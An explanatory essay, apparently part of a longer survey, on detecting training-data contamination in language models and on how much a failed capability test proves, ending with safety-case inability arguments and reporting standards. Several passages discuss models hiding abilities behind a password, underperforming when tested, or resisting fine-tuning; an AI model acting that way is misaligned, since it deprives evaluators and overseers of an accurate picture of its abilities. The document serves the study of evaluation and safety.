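Duan and colleagues tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models with up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, which is public, so they knew which texts had been used in training. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub, where the best result was about 0.72.

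They give two main reasons why membership inference works poorly. The first is that developers train on enormous collections and usually show the model each text only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. In their tests, membership inference worked better on models that had gone through their data several times. The second is that texts outside the training data share many phrases with texts inside it, as the Wikipedia articles did.

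The tests were also very sensitive to wording. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in a training text, the tests classified it as unseen, often more confidently than they did texts the model had never seen. The tests would therefore be of little use for finding semantic duplicates. It also isn't clear whether a paraphrase of a training text should count as seen. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, ask whether a model that trained on "Harry Potter drew his wand" has also trained on the same sentence in the passive.

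To find out whether a model was trained on a benchmark, a tester can combine evidence from many of the benchmark's problems, which should make a weak signal easier to detect. But *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that no method it examined could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had used for training. The signals were also less stable for industry models.

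Some newer methods need only the text a model writes, so researchers can use them on closed models. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the model the first half of a text, ask for 50 continuations, and measure how many word sequences these share with the real second half. The method seemed to work well at first, with an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o in a test on Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024.

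But articles from different years also cover different subjects, so the score may reflect the model's knowledge of older events rather than whether it saw a particular article. Hallinan and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, comparing old and new versions of the same articles. The AUC fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. It may have fallen partly because the two versions are similar, but these results are too close to guessing to show whether a model has seen a particular text.

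The method did better on data from later training stages, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85 for the TÜLU family of models. This is more encouraging because developers often add exercises at these stages. However, the texts the models had seen came from datasets the developers had chosen, while the unseen texts came from datasets they had rejected, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to memory.

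Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) that the performance of detectors that initially picked up contamination fell towards chance after the models went through reinforcement learning.

### Why a positive result is not proof

If a membership test indicates that a model trained on a certain problem, how convincing that is depends on the test's false-positive rate, the chance that it would give the same result if the model had not trained on the problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can calculate this rate for a large commercial model.

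Let x be the text and T(f, x) the score that the test gives it for model f. If a score in the range S counts as a positive result, then

*false-positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) is in S], where f is a model trained without x*

The false positive rate of a test for whether a model was trained on some data x is defined over many possible training runs, because the same data can produce somewhat different models. Researchers can estimate it for small models by training a hundred of them without x and counting how often the test wrongly gives a positive result. For a large commercial model, they have only one finished model, which may or may not have been trained on x. To run the same experiment, they would need to know all the other training data and the exact training method, and then pay for the training.

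Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing models. They can run the test on texts too new to be in the model's training data, but newer texts differ in subject and style, as the Wikipedia comparison showed. They can also use texts from just before and just after the date when the developer stopped collecting data. These texts are more alike, but the date may be wrong, or the developer may have collected from that source a year earlier.

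Another suggested test compares a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publishing a text also affects what other texts say. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had not been trained on the novels would still predict the real name much more easily, because that name appears in reviews, encyclopedias and fan fiction.

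This last objection matters more in court than in research on ability. A judge may need to know whether a company copied the novel itself, while a tester wants to know whether the problem appeared anywhere in the training data. For the tester, a blog post that explains the solution matters as much as the original test file. But the tester still needs the false-positive rate, because a model may also predict a problem's text easily for other reasons, such as its conventional wording.

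Zhang, Das and colleagues allow three exceptions:

- The owner of the data can add a random string, called a canary, before publishing it. If the model has not trained on the string, it has no reason to prefer it to the other strings the owner might have drawn. With N possible strings, the chance that the real one is among the model's k favourites is therefore at most k/N. For a random nine-digit number, a place in the top 1% gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%.
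- The owner can give the text a statistical watermark by slightly favouring a randomly chosen set of words. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which a later test can detect.
- Someone can get the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word. The model is very unlikely to do this by chance.

A benchmark's creator could use a canary to prove that a developer had trained on the test file. Finding no signal would be much weaker evidence that the developer had not, because the developer might have used a copy without the canary or a reworded version of the problems. Most existing benchmarks went online without a canary, and it is too late to add one to existing copies.

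### Private tests and recent problems

Because it is so hard to find out what a model has seen, many testers try to use problems that it cannot have seen.

One way to keep test problems out of training data is to keep them secret. Secrecy is hard to guarantee once researchers have sent the problems to the developer of a closed model, as the creators of GSM1k had to. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even tests with restricted access may reach training data indirectly, such as when one model trains on another's outputs. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to check for ambiguous problems and wrong answers, both of which have affected earlier studies of failure.

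Another way is to use problems written after the model's training data ends, which requires knowing when it ends. Zhang, Das and colleagues note that developers may update a model without changing the official date, and that OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. A tester can avoid this difficulty by writing the problems after the company releases the model, provided the company does not update it before the test.

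A problem's recent publication date shows only that its exact wording is new. Competition organizers may unknowingly set a problem that has appeared before in other words, and a model may have been trained on the earlier version. This is probably common with short exercises, where there are only so many things to ask. Large research-style problems with several unusual steps are less likely to have a close match in the training data, but nobody can rule one out without searching that data.

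### Generated problems and familiar kinds

A computer can also generate new problems each time someone runs a test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 kinds of task, from adding up lists to Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi. A program checks each answer, and the test leaves out any problem whose shortest solution would be too long for the model to write. This avoids two of the faults that critics found in the Apple puzzle study.

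Srivastava and colleagues argue that a model is very unlikely to have seen a generated problem before, because each task has, by their count, more than 10^15 possible problems. Even if the training data contained 10^12 of them, the chance that a problem drawn uniformly at random was among those would be less than 1 in 1,000.

The calculation is right if there are that many different problems. But their general formula counts combinations of settings and random seeds, and two seeds may produce the same problem. For Tower of Hanoi with 3 to 12 disks, they give a figure above 10^18. Each disk can start on any of three pegs, and the order on each peg is fixed, so n disks have 3^n starting positions. The total for 3 to 12 disks is fewer than 800,000 starting positions. The test also changes the names of the pegs, which makes the text new but leaves the solution the same.

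Other tasks do have an enormous number of possible inputs. There are 900^100 possible lists of 100 three-digit numbers, so a model has almost certainly never seen a randomly chosen one. But the problem of sorting a list is still very familiar to the model, because sorting is a standard exercise in programming courses and the web has many explanations and worked examples.

The same is true of most problems in BeyondBench. Srivastava and colleagues say that their method protects only against memorising exact instances, and they regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. Their generator is public, so a developer could also use it to produce millions of training problems. These could improve a model's score even if none of them appeared in the later test, just as training on half of the MuSR mysteries improved Olmo 3's score on the rest.

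Whether a model's training data matters depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can sort lists of 100 numbers, fresh random lists are an excellent test, however the model learned to sort. But success on those lists is almost irrelevant to the claim that the model can work out how to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem. Failure on a fresh problem is similarly ambiguous, because the problem's date or random origin does not show how much practice the model has had with problems of that class.

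A tester could try to invent a new kind of problem, but would still have to find out whether the training data contained an equivalent. Pellegrino and Mauro's knapsack puzzle, for example, looked new but was a restatement of Car Sequencing.

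## How strong a negative result can become

A language model can fail a test because of a poor prompt, a small budget or a faulty scoring program, even if it has the ability being tested. A failure is still evidence of inability whenever a model with the ability would probably have succeeded.

### What one failure is worth

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, where "ability" means success within a stated budget and with a stated amount of help. If the model has the ability, the test will reveal it 90% of the time. Out of 200 such models, 100 would lack the ability, and all of them would fail, ignoring lucky guesses. Of the 100 with the ability, 10 would fail. Since 100 of the 110 failures come from models that lack the ability, a failure raises the probability of inability from 50% to 91%. If the test revealed the ability only 30% of the time, 70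 of the models with the ability would fail, and the probability would rise only to 100/170, or 59%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. For a probe that reveals the ability with probability d,

*odds of inability after a failure = odds before × 1/(1 − d)*

A failure multiplies the odds of inability by 10 on the better probe and by about 1.4 on the worse one. People who start from different odds will still disagree after the test. Someone who gave inability only a 10% chance, perhaps because similar models had solved such problems, would raise it to 53% after a failure on the better probe.

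A model that lacks the ability can still pass a probe through lucky guesses or lenient scoring. If this happens with probability g, the factor becomes (1 − g)/(1 − d). With d = 90%, it is 9 when g is 10% but only 1.5 when g is 85%. A probe that nearly every model passes is therefore a poor way to show inability, even if models with the ability rarely fail it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning against the view that safety tests are close to worthless. In these tests, researchers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. A test that finds none can be strong evidence about a fairly common fault but almost no evidence about a rare one. Suppose 520 independent requests produce no harmful answers. This is about 14 times as probable if the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, but only 1.3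 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

### Why repeating a test adds little

Ten independent failures on the 30% probe would raise the probability of inability from 50% to 97%. But runs with the same setup share its faults. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the prompt prevents an able model from ever succeeding, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds 75% of the time. One attempt then reveals the ability 30% of the time, as before (0.4 × 0.75), but ten or more attempts reveal it only about 40% of the time. More failures therefore can't raise the probability of inability above 62.5%.

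If a model fails every question, the test itself may be faulty. Suppose a model gets all 40 questions wrong on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. A model that knew nothing would guess about ten right, and would miss all 40 only about once in 100,000 tests. A broken scoring program is a much more likely explanation, so 30 wrong answers out of 40 would have been better evidence of inability. When a systemic fault is possible, additional results that all agree can lower confidence in the conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers.

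Using more questions helps less if they resemble one another. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which n questions in groups of m count as roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of only 0.1, 500 questions written from 20 templates count as about 147. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

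According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), laboratories with identical software and equipment may share systematic errors, and evidence is strongest when it comes from independent methods that fail in different ways.

### Ruling out the other explanations

A tester can make a failure more informative by removing other possible causes. Suppose an able model would fail a probe 70% of the time: 25% because of the prompt, 20% because of the budget, 15% because of the answer format or scoring, and 10% for reasons nobody has thought of. If the tester removes the three known causes, an able model would fail only 10% of the time. A failure then raises the probability of inability to 91% instead of 59%.

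The easiest precaution is to have a person or a program solve every instance first, in the required format and within the model's token limit. This rules out the possibility that any solver would have failed, as any would on the River Crossing puzzles for six pairs.

Control tasks test each simpler skill on its own, as they did for the Alice puzzle. If a model fails a control task, the tester has found a narrower weakness and should work around it before concluding anything about the larger problem. For example, a model that miscopies a row of checkers may still be able to plan the moves.

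Testers can rule out any single answer format as the cause of a failure by asking for the answer in several formats. They might accept a list of moves, a program that prints the list, or a choice between a correct list and a faulty one. Some formats are harder than others, so success in one format refutes only a claim of inability that covers that format.

To rule out that a model failed because its budget was too small, the tester can keep raising the budget until the score levels off. If a model solves 31% of instances with 10,000 tokens, 44% with 20,000, and 47% with both 40,000 and 80,000, more tokens are unlikely to help much. The tester also has to check that the model used the extra tokens, since some models in the Apple study stopped well before the limit. A plateau applies only to one way of using the budget. For example, extra votes could not improve o4-mini's checker moves, but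 extra context did.

Fine-tuning, or further training on the class of problems, rules out the explanation that the model only needed a better prompt or some practice. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call training on correct demonstrations the "gold standard" for showing inability. They also list four ways in which it can miss an ability:

- The model may be able to solve the problem by a different method from the one in the demonstrations.
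- The training algorithm may fail to find good weights.
- The demonstrations may be too few or too similar.
- A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

Convolutional networks failed to recognise identical shapes because of their training algorithm. Clymer and colleagues consider failure under reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability than failure after training on demonstrations, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward but does little to help a model find that behaviour.

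All these precautions should raise d, but the tester still has to estimate it. The most direct way is to give the same probe to comparison systems that have the ability. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their probes detect the ability. If a probe detects the ability in only 6 of 20 capable systems, another system's failure on it is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability.

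The estimate may be wrong for the model under test because its ability may be harder to bring out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers hid abilities they knew a model had, for instance by training it to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. In another study, prompting alone recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but one kind of altered model needed fine-tuning before it would write good code again. A value of d measured on one task may therefore be much too high for another.

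That leaves the causes nobody has thought of, which the people who designed a probe are badly placed to find. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in a developer's argument. If several teams with enough money, time and access to the model try to overturn a negative result with different methods and all fail, the result becomes much stronger. If nobody has tried, the fact that it still stands is not evidence for it.

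### Which ability is missing

A student who gets 3 + 4 − 1 wrong may be bad at addition, bad at subtraction or just careless. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, use a similar sum to explain why a score supports a claim about capability only through a theory of what capability is. Most benchmarks rely on such a theory without stating it. Jo and Wilson compare four from educational testing:

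- In classical test theory, ability is the average score, apart from random error.
- In item response theory, the chance of a right answer depends on a hidden level of ability and on the question's difficulty, so two equal scores can indicate different abilities.
- Cognitive diagnostic models treat ability as a set of separate skills. Each question needs some of them, and the model allows for slips and lucky guesses.
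- Bayesian network models also use separate skills, but mastery of one skill can depend on another.

They applied all four theories to the answers of seven open models on eight tasks, such as choosing rhyming words, recommending movies and spotting sarcasm. The tasks included reworded versions of each question. The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was as accurate on the sarcasm questions as on harder questions about word categories, and its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm.

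The theories with separate skills gave different explanations for failure. In the cognitive diagnostic model, poor movie recommendations lowered the estimate of a language model's social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge and attributed some of the errors to a lack of it, so its estimates of social reasoning from the same answers were markedly higher. A researcher could have reported that a language model was bad at social reasoning without realising that the conclusion depended on which skills the theory included.

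Jo and Wilson chose the skills and their connections as a demonstration, and most of the other skill estimates were similar under both theories. The experiment does not show that every claim of inability is arbitrary. A control task that tested knowledge of movies separately could help decide between the two explanations.

They also point out that all four theories normally treat errors as random, but a language model's errors can depend systematically on the wording. Most benchmarks use one wording per question, written by the same people or the same process, so the average can be wrong even over many questions. Jo and Wilson propose that testers publish an "Evaluation Card" explaining what a higher score means, which skills the tasks need, and what the tester varied or kept fixed. Where possible, testers should also check whether their conclusions hold under another theory.

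### What the examiner can tell apart

Mahran's own theory, from October 2026, is about the examiner, who may be a person or another model. Mahran groups together inputs that an agent cannot tell apart and assumes that the agent's response depends only on the group. An examiner who cannot tell two answers apart therefore has to give them the same mark.

In Mahran's example, a judge marks worked solutions but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning may be valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only ten. A model that understands the reasoning can give the same replies as one that ignores it, and the judge can't tell them apart. But a model that misreads every 8 as a 3 must give the same reply to both digits. If the digits need different replies and the judge tests both, the model will fail at least one.

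From this, Mahran proves that a model that can distinguish everything the examiner can distinguish can pass any test the examiner can grade, provided every question has an acceptable reply. Passing all such tests therefore shows that the model draws distinctions at least as fine as the examiner's, but not how much finer they may be. Harder questions don't change this if the same examiner grades them. An examiner who also read the model's reasoning could learn more.

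A model's failure on a test shows that it lacks a distinction only if it answered as well as it could, and a model may underperform when tested. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on a model's behaviour must assume that the model cooperates.

The theory makes the idealised assumptions that an agent either can or cannot tell two inputs apart and that the examiner tries every input. It also covers only part of what ability requires, since a program that copies its input treats every input differently but cannot solve anything. More importantly, Mahran's result is about what a test can establish with certainty. A tester can still learn something from a failure by including the chance that the model isn't cooperating in 1 − d, the chance that an able model fails.

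### Arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous

AI developers use negative results to argue that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a safety case can contain. The simplest is an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause the harm even without any restrictions.

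Asking a model to carry out a real attack would be dangerous, so testers use safer substitutes called proxy tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest ways a model might add to the danger, such as helping a novice find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. It turns these into practice hacking exercises and compares the model's results with an apprentice's. The argument also has to show that the exercises represent real attacks well and that the model performed as well as it can. Entirely new kinds of attack are hard to test for in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

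Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, stated or unstated. They also say that their own template does not guarantee safety, because some of its claims could be false. Clymer and colleagues expected such arguments to stop working as models improved, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

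Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that tests can establish a minimum for a model's ability but not a maximum. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's full ability, and better software around the model or further training may reveal more. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model new tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

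This example is a good reason to distrust low scores, but the 5% score already showed that the model could sometimes exploit such flaws, so it was never evidence of complete inability. Clymer and colleagues recommend establishing a margin of safety by showing that a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. They give GPT-2, a very weak early model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Better prompts might improve its results, but they would have to improve them enormously to make it dangerous.

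Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess whether people can misuse a current model. The testers only need to be better than any attacker at bringing out the model's dangerous abilities, even if they miss some. They may have advantages, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model. But they lose these advantages if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them, and a government's experts may be better than the testers anyway. Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem even harder for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester has found.

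The best reply to their objection is that deciding to release a model requires a limit on the risk, not proof of inability. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period of use. Kaur shows how to calculate how much evidence a decision requires. Suppose a regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The odds that the model is safe must then be at least 100 to 1. If the odds start even, and the model fails on a probe that detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present, they rise to only 10 to 1. Failures on two such probes would raise them to 100 to 1, but only if the probes are independent, meaning that when one misses the ability, the other is no more likely to miss it.

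Real safety arguments have more steps, each of which can be wrong. Barrett and colleagues examined seven components of an argument about cyberattacks. Being 95% confident in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. They doubt that developers could reach such confidence, especially when predicting future events. One remedy is to support the same claim with several different arguments. Another is to replace the claim that there is no risk with a weaker one, for instance that the chance of damage above a certain amount is no more than a stated percentage.

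Barnett and Thiergart are right that no series of failed tests can prove an upper limit on a model's abilities. Whether their broader statement that tests "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities" is true depends on the test. If a model fails easy versions of a task even after fine-tuning, and the same test reliably detects the ability in comparison systems, the evidence can be strong. It may still be too weak for a decision about a catastrophe.

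### How to state a negative finding

A defensible negative finding has to name the conditions under which the model failed. Carro and colleagues include the model's exact version as well as the setup and budget. Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed a 13-item checklist for reporting such tests. The most important details fit into one sentence:

*In month T, version V of model M solved k of n instances drawn at random from distribution D, with setup s and budget b for each instance, after elicitation effort E; with 95% confidence, its success rate under these conditions is below u.*

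If the researchers used a comparison system, they should also report how often the probe detected that system's ability. If they tried several prompts, they should choose the best one on separate instances, because the top score among many prompts is partly luck.

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a paper with the claim "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" in its abstract. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o mini, with a simple prompt and without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. With invented figures for the missing details, the claim becomes:

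*In March 2026, GPT-4o mini (version of July 18, 2024) gave the correct main diagnosis in 80 of 200 cases drawn at random from one hospital's emergency admissions in 2025, with a single prompt, no examples, no reasoning mode, no tools or web search, and one answer of up to 1,000 tokens per case, after no attempt to find a better prompt; with 95% confidence, its success rate under these conditions is below 47%.*
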